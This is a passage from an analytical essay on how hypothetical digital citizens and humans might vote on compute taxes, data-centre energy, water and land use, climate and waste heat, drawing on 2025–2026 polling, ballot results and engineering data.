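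Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study a "token tax" for this purpose. A token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so places without AI companies would also benefit. The tax would apply only to final consumption, not to businesses that buy AI services to make something else. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that companies could pass the cost on to consumers, and that in the worst case people who can barely afford AI services would lose access to them.

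The tax was designed for an economy in which humans are still the main consumers, not for a later stage in which AI systems also consume resources. Digital citizens would be buying compute for themselves in that later stage. Hanson estimated that most emulated minds would spend more than a quarter of their income on staying in operation. If they bore the full cost of a 10% tax on that spending, they would lose at least 2.5% of their income. A human who spent 2% of her income on AI services would lose 0.2%.

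Exempting business use would help digital citizens only while they were at work. An employer could count a digital worker's thinking as a business expense during office hours, but the same thinking in the evening would be taxed as final consumption. Digital citizens would also have a reason to run on their own hardware, where there would be no token sales to tax. Irwin and colleagues regard privately run models as a core problem for enforcement and suggest research into ways to monitor chips directly, which could mean tax inspectors measuring how much a digital citizen thinks.

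The choice between taxing tokens and taxing computation would also divide digital citizens. A brain emulation might produce tokens only when it spoke or wrote, so it would owe little under a token tax. But if it needed 100 times as many floating-point operations as a compact AI system with the same job, it would owe 100 times as much under a tax on operations. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens partly because the tax on a given piece of work would stay the same as models became more efficient. Under a tax on operations, a model that did the same work with half the computation would pay half the tax. That would favor efficient minds, and emulations might not be able to become as efficient without changing how they think.

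Part of the case for special taxes on AI would disappear once digital minds were citizens. Supporters of such taxes argue that governments tax human wages more heavily than capital, which encourages firms to replace workers with machines. A digital citizen who earned a wage would already pay income tax on it, so a compute tax would make her pay more than a human colleague with the same salary. A government that still wanted the revenue could exempt enough compute to run one mind at human speed, much as Britain charges no value-added tax on most food. The tax would then fall mainly on fast minds, though a mind that could run as several slower copies might avoid it by claiming an exemption for each.

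## What do disputes over data centres show about energy and land?

People already vote on how much electricity, water and land data centres should get. These disputes are the closest thing we can observe so far to a conflict between humans and digital citizens, but they are evidence only of how humans might react.

### How much electricity data centres use

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, and raised that projection to about 1,000 in November 2026. At the earlier estimate of 143 watts for a brain-scale digital mind on current chips,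 485 terawatt-hours a year would run about 390 million minds. That is more than the population of the United States, although most of today's data centres do other work on less efficient hardware.

Data centres cluster. A 3% share of the world's electricity would probably not divide many electorates if it were spread evenly, but data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in Virginia, compared with about 4.5% in the United States as a whole. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that developers have proposed 140 data centres in Britain, which could together need 50 gigawatts, or 5 gigawatts more than the country's present peak demand. Many will never be built, but each proposal can still alarm the people who live near the site. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, quotes a resident who compared an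 800-megawatt campus to a "new city" and expected it to use nearly five times as much power as all the local homes, businesses and public buildings combined.

### Household bills, water and farmland

Many voters believe that data centres make their electricity more expensive. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill.

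But evidence up to 2024 suggests that data centres lowered household electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, capacity grew by 160% in the average household's state, which would have cut the household's rates by about 6%.

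Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much people use them. Suppose a town's grid costs $60 million a year to maintain and supplies a million megawatt-hours, which cost another $40 each to generate. The average price is $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys half a million megawatt-hours more. If the existing equipment can cope, the town spreads the same $60 million over more sales and the average price falls to $80. But if the town has to build new lines and power stations, and the extra supply costs $160 per megawatt-hour, the average price rises to $120. New demand raises the average price whenever the new supply costs more than the old average.

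Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would be built. They argue that, after accounting for a state's population and economic output, those plans are linked to today's electricity prices only through data centres. But the plans predict data centres only weakly, and the highways could have affected electricity prices by attracting other industry. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electricity companies, which gain when demand grows.

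Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect, and may already have done so in some places. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power stations for peak demand. The price in its 2024 auction was about nine times the price in the previous one, and the market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres. In the same year, Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres were paying their share of the system's costs, but expected further growth to raise other customers' bills. Voters who blame data centres for past increases may therefore be mistaken, but data centres may raise their bills over the next ten years.

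A regulator could also charge the data centre the full $160 for its new supply and leave everyone else's price at $100. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other ratepayers. Voters then have to trust the companies and the regulator, and many don't.

The amount of water at stake varies even more from place to place. The Virginia auditors found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building, while a few used much more. Those few could matter a great deal in a desert, even if they would matter little in a wet county. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) mentions residents of Tucson, Arizona, who opposed a project over its water use. Operators can often save water by cooling their servers with sealed systems, but these tend to use more electricity, so a company can settle a dispute over water in a way that worsens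 the dispute over the grid.

Data centres make farmland scarce only locally. The United States has more than 4,000 data centres. Even if each covered 500 acres, far more than most do, together they would take up about 0.2% of the country's farmland. That is little comfort to people who live beside fields that are about to be built on. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* reports that many residents of Saline, Michigan, opposed a $16 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, partly because of the farmland it would replace. The farmers who wanted to sell their land supported it. The township board refused to rezone the site, but it settled after the developer and the landowners sued, and construction began.

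### When homes and data centres need the same connection

In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders in the west London boroughs of Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow that the local grid had no spare capacity. Some large housing projects might have to wait until 2035 for a connection. Data centres along the M4 motorway had already reserved much of the capacity, and network companies handled applications in the order they arrived. The authority, the regulator and the network companies later found ways to connect smaller housing projects sooner.

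In Dublin, data centres had to wait for grid connections. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, more than all urban homes combined. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator that, in assessing data centres' requests to connect, it should consider whether the area had spare capacity and whether the centre could generate its own power or reduce its use when asked. The grid operator then stopped offering data centres new connections in Dublin, and expected this to last until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy allowing data centres to connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

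The same shortage delayed homes in one city and data centres in the other because the cities had different rules for allocating connections. Voters chose neither rule directly. South Dublin's councillors voted to ban new data centres in 2022, but the national government overruled them. Digital citizens would have good reason to care about such rules, because a first-come, first-served queue would favour whichever group had planned further ahead, while the Irish policy would require digital citizens to bring their own power supply.

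The IEA recommends connecting data centres to the grid sooner if they agree to use less power when it is under strain. This works well for a company, which loses some revenue on a few cold evenings. If digital citizens lived in the data centre, the same agreement would slow or pause them when their human neighbours' heating strained the grid. They might accept that in exchange for a quick connection or a lower price, but they would presumably want a say in how often it happened.

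*The Infrastructure Divide* describes a third case, in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. A vice-president of the public electricity company told local councillors that the province was at real risk of running out of power and needed a new gas and diesel plant. Meanwhile, provincial agencies were encouraging a 400-megawatt data centre. A resident who posted about this on Reddit was angry with the government for doing both. Grid strain, contested approvals and declining trust in developers and local governments appear throughout the posts in the study, though Reddit users are not a representative sample of local residents.

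### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 47 local measures about data centres. Lundry, who ran a website tracking the measures, reports that supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Across all 47 measures, about 260,000 people voted, and 73% of them chose the restriction.

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn all four.

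Voters were not simply saying yes or no to whatever was in front of them. In 13 of the measures, a "yes" would have allowed a data centre, and the data centre lost every time. In most of the others, a "yes" meant a restriction, and the restriction won. The exact question did matter, however:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centres at all (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
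| Whether to allow a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| A procedure that did not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required a large data centre to post a bond before it could seek a tax break, and passed with 87%. The restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. If digital citizens shared a town with humans, a vote on a particular data centre would probably divide them much more than a vote on how the town handles planning applications.

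These 47 places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody local is already angry. But national voter surveys on the same day gave similar results. CBS News and NBC News each found that 76% opposed a data centre in their community. The Associated Press found that about three quarters did, with majorities in both Republican and Democratic states. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes the AP survey as covering about 80,000 people.

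Opposition to data centres depends heavily on distance, and many people seem willing to let data centres use electricity as long as they are built somewhere else. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found the same pattern among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

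Some of the opposition extends beyond local projects. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (August 2026) reported that 51% thought new data centres were bad for the country and only 20% thought they were good. The difference from the New Jersey results may come from the state, the timing or the wording of the questions.

### Whether data centres decided any elections

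People who oppose a data centre do not necessarily choose a candidate because of it. NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the Associated Press survey, about one in four called AI data centres crucial. But when the polling company TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters in late October to name the most important issue in their vote, 3% chose data centres, which ranked 14th out of 15 issues.

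TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording. It split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to those who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. Asking "how much" encourages people to give an issue at least some credit, which is easier to withhold when the question is yes-or-no.

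OpenAI, which needs data centres for its models, paid for the survey and had an interest in making the issue look small. It may have welcomed an experiment that cast doubt on higher figures, but its interests can't easily explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample. An NBC poll in October also found that only 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported in September that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than twice as many as in December but far fewer than named the cost of living or jobs.

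Christian Britschgi of the libertarian magazine Reason thinks the low figures miss part of the effect. He argues that people mainly fear data centres will raise electricity prices, so some of the voters who chose the cost of living may have had data centres in mind. Lundry makes the related argument that data centres gave voters a way to act on a broader grievance about prices, because people can't vote against the price of groceries but can vote against a large campus at the edge of town.

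Several candidates who attacked data centres won. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from Jon Husted after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Republicans were unpopular for many other reasons. Britschgi notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, perhaps because their Republican opponents had turned against data centres too. Candidates also choose advertisements to suit their race, so neither pattern can show how the issue affected the results.

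CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community but still voted for Republican candidates. This fits the earlier five-step model, in which a referendum divides groups more sharply than a general election.

### Who opposes data centres, and why

Opposition to local data centres has grown quickly. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to half in October. In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed a local data centre, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Pollsters word the question differently, so trends are more reliable within a single series than across several.

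The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while opinions of AI itself hardly changed. Opposition to a local data centre seems to depend little on what people think of AI. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country (29% against 54%), but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%).

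Majorities in both parties are opposed, though Democrats are more so:

| Survey in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March (strongly opposed) | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June and July (opposed) | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| CBS exit poll, November (opposed) | 87% | 78% | 62% |

Most Republicans agree with most Democrats on the issue, though that may change. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an obvious interest in that result, and Boudreau found that many people trusted neither party on the subject. But if one party keeps winning votes by opposing data centres, the two parties' supporters may come to differ more.

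Opponents of data centres mostly give material reasons. In Gallup's follow-up survey in April, half of them mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, including traffic and a wish to use the land for something else. A similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. In a June survey of 3,200 people, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that "water" and "power" were the most common words in the answers of both Republican and Democratic opponents.

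Opinions on these separate matters also tend to move together. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) reports views of their effects on the environment, home energy costs, quality of life, local jobs and tax revenue. Democrats were more negative than Republicans on all five. People who had heard a lot about data centres were also more negative on all five than people who had heard a little, even though knowing more about water use is no reason to think worse of the effect on tax revenue. In the Virginia survey, about 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five listed factors had influenced them. That figure is probably too high, since people readily agree that something mattered when a pollster suggests it. Still, energy, water, land and household bills appear to form something close to a single issue dimension.

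Data centres may unite people with different objections partly because each one needs land, power and water at once. A council that approves the building also decides, in effect, who gets the land and the power. People who first object to the noise meet people who object to the water use, and both sign the same petition. A vote on a new national transmission line, or on the price of water, would not necessarily bring the same people together.

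### Who supports data centres

Two thirds of the supporters in Gallup's survey gave economic reasons, including 55% who mentioned jobs and 13% who mentioned tax revenue. Pew found that 25% of Americans thought data centres were good for local jobs and 15% thought they were bad. For tax revenue, the figures were 23% and 12%.

Most data-centre jobs come during construction. American building-trades unions have supported many projects because a large campus can employ electricians and pipefitters for years, though it needs few workers for its size once it is running. Owners of suitable land can also make far more by selling it than by farming it or living on it. In Prince William County, Virginia, homeowners along one rural road organised to sell their properties together for a huge data-centre development, while other residents fought it. The county board approved the rezoning in 2023, but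 a judge voided it in 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice.

Local governments tax the buildings and the equipment inside. In neighbouring Loudoun County, data centres provide more than a third of the county government's general revenue, which has helped keep taxes on homes down. The overall gain to the public is smaller, because states often give up other taxes to attract the industry. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from its sales tax, which its auditors estimate cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The state bears most of that loss while the county collects the property tax, so county officials can favour a project that does little for the state budget.

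Some opponents would change sides for a payment. The Virginia survey asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would win them over, and the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 1.5% of the price of the project in Saline. If half the non-supporters accepted, support would rise from under 20% to nearly 60%. People might ask for more or less if the offer were real. Also, 22% of the non-supporters would accept only payments above $1 million. Most of the opposition seems to be about costs, which a fair deal might settle, but a sizeable minority seems to object on principle.

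Digital citizens who wanted a data centre could therefore look for human allies among construction workers, landowners and county officials, and offer the neighbours a rebate. But if the copying of digital minds kept their wages close to the cost of the electricity they run on, they might have little money to offer.

### If digital citizens had voted too

*What AI Speaks for Your Community* had AI models play local residents and give opinions on data centres. Their support exceeded opposition by about 41 percentage points in Taylor County, Texas, but trailed it by 5 points in Loudoun County. Because the models were imitating humans, their answers don't show what a digital mind would want for itself. They are a poor guide even to what humans think, given how many real voters were opposed a year later.

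We can instead add imaginary digital voters to the real results. In the 47 local measures, 27% of the human voters sided with the data centre. If digital citizens had made up a share *d* of all voters and had all sided with it too, its total would have been *d* + 0.27(1 − *d*), which passes one half when *d* is about 32%. With 60 humans and 40 digital citizens, for example, the data centre would have won by 56 votes to 44. Most humans would have been on the losing side, but the digital citizens could not have won without the 16 humans who voted with them.

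This assumes that humans would vote as they do now, which is doubtful. Some object to the companies more than to the machines. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. When asked what worried them about data centres, 15% chose harms from AI. Secret deals and distant shareholders would matter less if the digital minds in a data centre owned it and came to council meetings. Complaints about bills and resources would remain. In the same survey, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use.

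If digital citizens lived in data centres, the legal meaning of a town's ban on the buildings would also change. The ban would keep out a class of citizens as well as an industry, much as some American suburbs once used zoning to keep out poor and black families. Courts might strike it down, though they might allow a limit on power use that applied equally to every building. Some humans who now vote against data centres would feel uneasy about voting against neighbours. Others might oppose data centres more fiercely, because the votes of the digital residents could change who ran the town.

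## Would digital citizens need a habitable climate?

Humans and digital citizens could divide a region's electricity between them, but they would have to share its climate. If both need much the same climate, they have a reason to vote together on the environment even while they compete for electricity. If digital citizens could do well on an Earth too hot for humans, environmental votes would also divide the two groups. The evidence comes from models of the human body, engineering standards for servers, estimates of climate damage to data centres and the physics of heat. It concerns what each group could survive, which is only part of what would decide their votes.

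### Cities too hot for humans

If bad weather and pollution need not harm digital minds, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, these minds could live where humans can't. Hanson expects brain emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities, where pipes might bring in icy slurry and carry out near-boiling water. Some of the hardware would then be just as hot, so humans could not live there. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, adds that he expects these cities to stand near the poles and the sea, where cooling is easiest, perhaps starting in Norway.

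Because the cities would be few, humans could at first live almost anywhere else. According to Reason, Hanson still thinks the natural world's long-run prospects are poor, because later economies could fill the Earth within a few decades. But he assumes competitive markets with little regulation. A democracy with human voters might regulate where these cities are built and how much hot water they release into the sea. The digital residents of a city cooled by ice and cold seawater would also have their own reason to want the poles to stay cold.

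### What humans and servers can stand

Humans cool themselves mainly by sweating, and sweat evaporates poorly in damp air, so the heat they can survive depends on humidity. In *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) modelled the air temperature at which a healthy person in the shade would die of heat stroke within six hours.

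Data-centre engineers use temperature ranges from ASHRAE, an American engineering society. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) gives the ranges for ordinary air-cooled servers. Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* adds a stricter range for densely packed ones, and NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the company's newest liquid-cooled machines.

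| Who or what | Upper limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Young adult, 10% humidity | 53°C | Vanos and colleagues |
| Young adult, 50% humidity | 43°C | Vanos and colleagues |
| Young adult, 100% humidity | 34°C | Vanos and colleagues |
| Adult over 65, 10% humidity | 46°C | Vanos and colleagues |
| Ordinary air-cooled server, recommended | 27°C | Van Geet and Sickinger |
| Ordinary air-cooled server, allowable | 32–45°C, depending on class | Van Geet and Sickinger |
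| Dense air-cooled server, allowable | 25°C | Upsite |
| NVIDIA Rubin server | 45°C (temperature of the coolant going in) | NVIDIA |

The human figures are outer limits. Vanos and colleagues count only deaths from heat stroke, although heat also kills people through heart and kidney failure. *How hot is too hot for people?* reviews a model in which a healthy young adult doing light activity indoors at 50% humidity can no longer lose heat fast enough above 39.5°C. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, argues against relying on any single threshold, because sun and wind often matter as much as temperature and humidity. For servers, "allowable" means that manufacturers have tested whether the equipment works at that temperature, not whether it stays reliable.

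An air-cooled server therefore needs a more tightly controlled climate than a human does. A 30°C room would be uncomfortable for an office worker but above the temperature limit for a densely packed rack. NVIDIA's liquid-cooled design tolerates more heat. Its coolant enters at up to 45°C, leaves at about 55°C, and releases its heat to the outside air through large radiators. These radiators could keep working on a 35°C day at 100% humidity, when a human without air conditioning would die within hours. On a 50°C desert day with very dry air, a healthy young adult could survive in the shade with enough water, but the radiators could not cool the liquid to 45°C without refrigeration. NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, says its design might need refrigeration for about 1% of the year in some climates, and acknowledges that cooling is harder in Phoenix than in the Scottish Highlands.

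Humans can cool their buildings too, but they also have to farm, build and travel outdoors. Researchers often treat six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C (equivalent to 35°C air at full humidity) as the limit of human survival. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites an early estimate that such heat would occur somewhere every year only if the world warmed by 5 to 7°C. Later models suggested that 3 to 4°C of warming could occasionally bring it to the Persian Gulf and South Asia. A liquid-cooled data centre could keep running in heat that forced people to leave the surrounding city, as long as somebody still maintained the power lines.

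### What a worse climate would do to data centres

Hotter weather would make digital minds more expensive to run, but they could survive the increase. NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that letting a cooling plant run one degree warmer cuts its energy costs by about 4%. If each degree of outdoor warming raised those costs by about the same amount, three degrees would increase an old data centre's electricity use by roughly 5%, assuming that 40% of its power went on cooling.

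The more serious risk is that cooling fails in extreme heat. When London reached 40°C in July 2022, cooling failed at data centres belonging to Google and Oracle. It also failed at two that served Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals, where doctors had to work on paper. Human patients and any digital citizens on those machines would both have wanted the government to provide infrastructure built for hotter summers.

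XDI, a company that sells climate-risk analysis, modelled 2,595 planned data centres for its *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026). If developers build them to a low standard of resilience, 154 (6%) would face a high risk of damage from hazards such as floods, storms and forest fires. "High" means expected yearly damage of at least 1% of the cost of rebuilding, not counting the servers. In South East Asia the share is 20%, which tougher construction would cut to 11%. All six planned sites in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, France, would remain at high risk even with tougher construction, mainly from coastal flooding.

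XDI reached a similar figure for more than 8,600 data centres in 2025. Sustainability Online's *Climate change poses a growing risk to data centre infrastructure* reports that 6.25% were at high risk, and that XDI expected climate change to raise this to 7.13%. The overall increase is small, but DCNN Magazine's *Global data centres face rising climate risks, XDI report warns* lists New Jersey, Hamburg, Shanghai and Tokyo among the hubs where between 20% and 64% of data centres would be at high risk by 2050.

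Damage to data centre buildings is a minor part of the problem. XDI modelled climate-related disruption at 138 existing and planned data centres in Europe. It estimated that they would be out of action for close to 2% of the year, or about a week, when failures of power, water, transport, suppliers and the regional economy were included. Without those failures, the estimate was a tenth as much, less than a day. These figures come from a vendor's model rather than recorded outages, but if they are even roughly right, digital citizens would have a strong interest in flood defences and sturdier power lines, which also protect humans.

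Digital citizens could escape a local disaster more easily than humans. A mind with a backup elsewhere would need only spare chips and a network connection to leave a flooded city. But if everyone in a large data centre had to move at once, there might not be enough spare chips.

New chips also come from places that a worse climate could disrupt. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene halted mining at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, the main source of the very pure quartz used to make silicon for chips. The mines began to reopen within weeks. During Taiwan's drought in 2021, the government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland, while TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, brought in water by truck. Chipmakers and farmers both wanted rain, but until it came they competed for the same water.

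Digital minds run on chips that wear out, and human workers still mine the quartz for new ones, run the factories and repair the power grid. A climate that drove those workers away would therefore threaten digital minds too. This is probably the strongest reason for digital citizens to want an Earth that suits humans, but it would weaken as robots took over the work.

### Emissions, local pollution and wildlife

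Different environmental issues could divide voters in different ways. A carbon tax would affect digital citizens mainly through the price of electricity. Gas power emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If all the power came from gas and the tax were $50 a tonne, a brain-scale mind drawing 143 watts, the earlier estimate for current chips, would pay about $25 a year. The average American, whose share of national emissions is around 14 tonnes a year, would pay about $700. A brain emulation drawing half a megawatt would pay about $88,000. On a grid without fossil fuels, neither digital mind would pay any carbon tax on its electricity. Compact AI systems might therefore accept a carbon tax more readily than human drivers, while emulations might oppose it until the grid stopped using fossil fuels.

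Local air pollution divides the two groups more clearly. Gas turbines beside a data centre can supply power years before a grid connection does, but people nearby breathe the fumes. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, have fought the turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI installed for its data centre. Digital citizens running in such a data centre would use the electricity without risking asthma. Dirty air could still harm them, because some polluting gases corrode the silver and copper in servers, especially in damp conditions. Van Geet and Sickinger give a recommended humidity limit of 70% for clean air and 50% where tests find too much corrosion. But an operator can filter the air in a building far more easily than a city can clean it for everyone.

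Water could become less divisive. According to NVIDIA, conventional cooling towers use roughly 2.6 million gallons a year for each megawatt, and its liquid-cooled design can bring that close to zero in favourable climates. If the design performed that well in ordinary use, digital citizens could support strict limits on water use with little sacrifice, at least in cool places.

Wildlife is the issue in which digital citizens have the smallest material stake. Humans depend on insects to pollinate crops and on healthy seas for fish, while a digital mind needs neither. But most humans who vote for a nature reserve do so because they like forests or think other species matter for their own sake, not because they need the reserve for food. Digital citizens might feel the same. Opinion on wildlife could therefore depend more on values than on needs, at least until digital citizens wanted to build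 on protected land.

### Waste heat

Cutting emissions would not make unlimited growth in energy use safe. Almost all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat, whether it powers an oven or a digital mind. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how much this heat would eventually warm a planet like Earth.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. Human energy use adds about 0.04 watts, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts from greenhouse gases that people have emitted. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If energy use adds *Q* watts per square metre, the average temperature therefore rises from 288 kelvin (15°C) by

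Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Balbi and Lingam take a rise of 6°C as a level that might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. They also cite an estimate that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans. At about 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space. By the formula, these rises take roughly 20, 42 and 172 watts per square metre. If energy use grows by a fraction *a* each year, the time to reach *Q* is ln(*Q*/0.04)/ln(1 + *a*) years from now:

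| Annual growth in energy use | Years to 6°C | Years to 12°C | Years to 42°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 700 | 840 |
| 2% (average since about 1800) | 320 | 350 | 420 |
| 3% | 210 | 240 | 280 |
| 30% | 24 | 27 | 32 |

Balbi and Lingam estimate that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. They count from the start of exponential growth, which for humans was about 1800, so the table gives shorter times because it counts from today. Their model is deliberately simple and leaves out changes in clouds, ice and greenhouse gases, which they think would probably make the warming worse. The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on such details. If each unit of energy added only a tenth as much heat, 2% annual growth would still produce the same heating about 116 years later.

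Nobody knows whether energy use would keep growing like this. It could slow, because economies can grow by using energy more efficiently and birth rates are falling in most countries. But digital minds are a reason to take the faster rows seriously, because they could copy themselves as fast as someone could build the hardware. At 30% growth, the 0.01% share proposed for humans would take 35 years to equal all of today's output. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, the Earth would pass the 42°C mark three years before that.

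Solar power delays the problem, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. In the ideal case, it adds only about 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil power for the same energy. At 2% growth, the delay would be about 60 years. It would be shorter with real panels, which waste much of the light they absorb. Sunlight collected in space and beamed down would add heat just as a nuclear plant does.

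Hardware can also get too hot. With 42°C of warming, Earth's average temperature would be 57°C, too hot to cool NVIDIA's servers without refrigeration. If energy use grew by 2% a year, Earth would reach that temperature only about 70 years after large areas became uninhabitable for humans. Unless hardware improved a great deal, digital citizens who had refused to limit energy use to protect humans would soon have to limit it to keep their own hardware running.

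A limit on waste heat need not be severe at first. If voters capped it at one watt per square metre, the world could still use 25 times as much energy as it does now, and warming would be about 0.3°C by the formula. Energy use would reach the cap in 160 years if it grew by 2% a year, or in about 12 years if it grew by 30%.

### Computing in orbit

Digital minds in space would release their heat there and would need no farmland or river water. Several companies are trying to put data centres in orbit, though for cheap solar power rather than to protect the Earth from waste heat. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an NVIDIA H100, a powerful AI chip, and used it to run and train small language models. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month and plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications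 regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

Google says that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. It calculated that launching and running an orbital data centre would cost roughly as much as the electricity for a similar one on Earth once launch prices fell to about $200 a kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s. The cheapest launches cost several times that price when Google published the plan. Google's AI chips held up well in a radiation test, but the company listed cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability in orbit as unsolved engineering problems.

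Cooling a satellite is hard because, in a vacuum, it can lose heat only by radiating it. At 50°C, an ideal panel radiates about 1,230 watts per square metre, counting both faces. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about eight hectares of such panels, and more if sunlight warmed them.

Distance would also matter to fast minds. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. By the same ratio, a mind 650 kilometres overhead, the height in Google's design, could run at up to about 23 times human speed and still talk easily with someone on the ground. A mind in orbit could still vote, but the fastest minds might prefer a dense city on Earth or a tight cluster of satellites.

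Moving computing to orbit would not end the dispute over the Earth's environment either. Factories on the ground would still make the chips, and rockets would pollute the air. If a million satellites lasted five years each, about 550 a day would burn up in the atmosphere, with effects on the ozone layer that scientists do not yet understand well. For the next decade or two, orbit is more likely to hold a small share of the world's computing than to give digital citizens a habitat of their own.

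### Which votes would split, and when

The timing depends less on the calendar than on when machines can build and repair hardware without human help.

| Vote | While humans still do that work | Once machines can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Flood defences and stronger power lines | Mostly together | Together where both groups live in the same region |
| Carbon tax | Divided by how much energy a voter uses and how clean the grid is | Split likely if the grid still burns fossil fuels |
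| Gas turbines near homes | Split | Split |
| Land for wildlife | Divided mainly by values | Split likely if digital citizens need the land |
| Limit on total waste heat | Little at stake for centuries at 1–3% growth | Sharp split within decades if growth reaches 30% |

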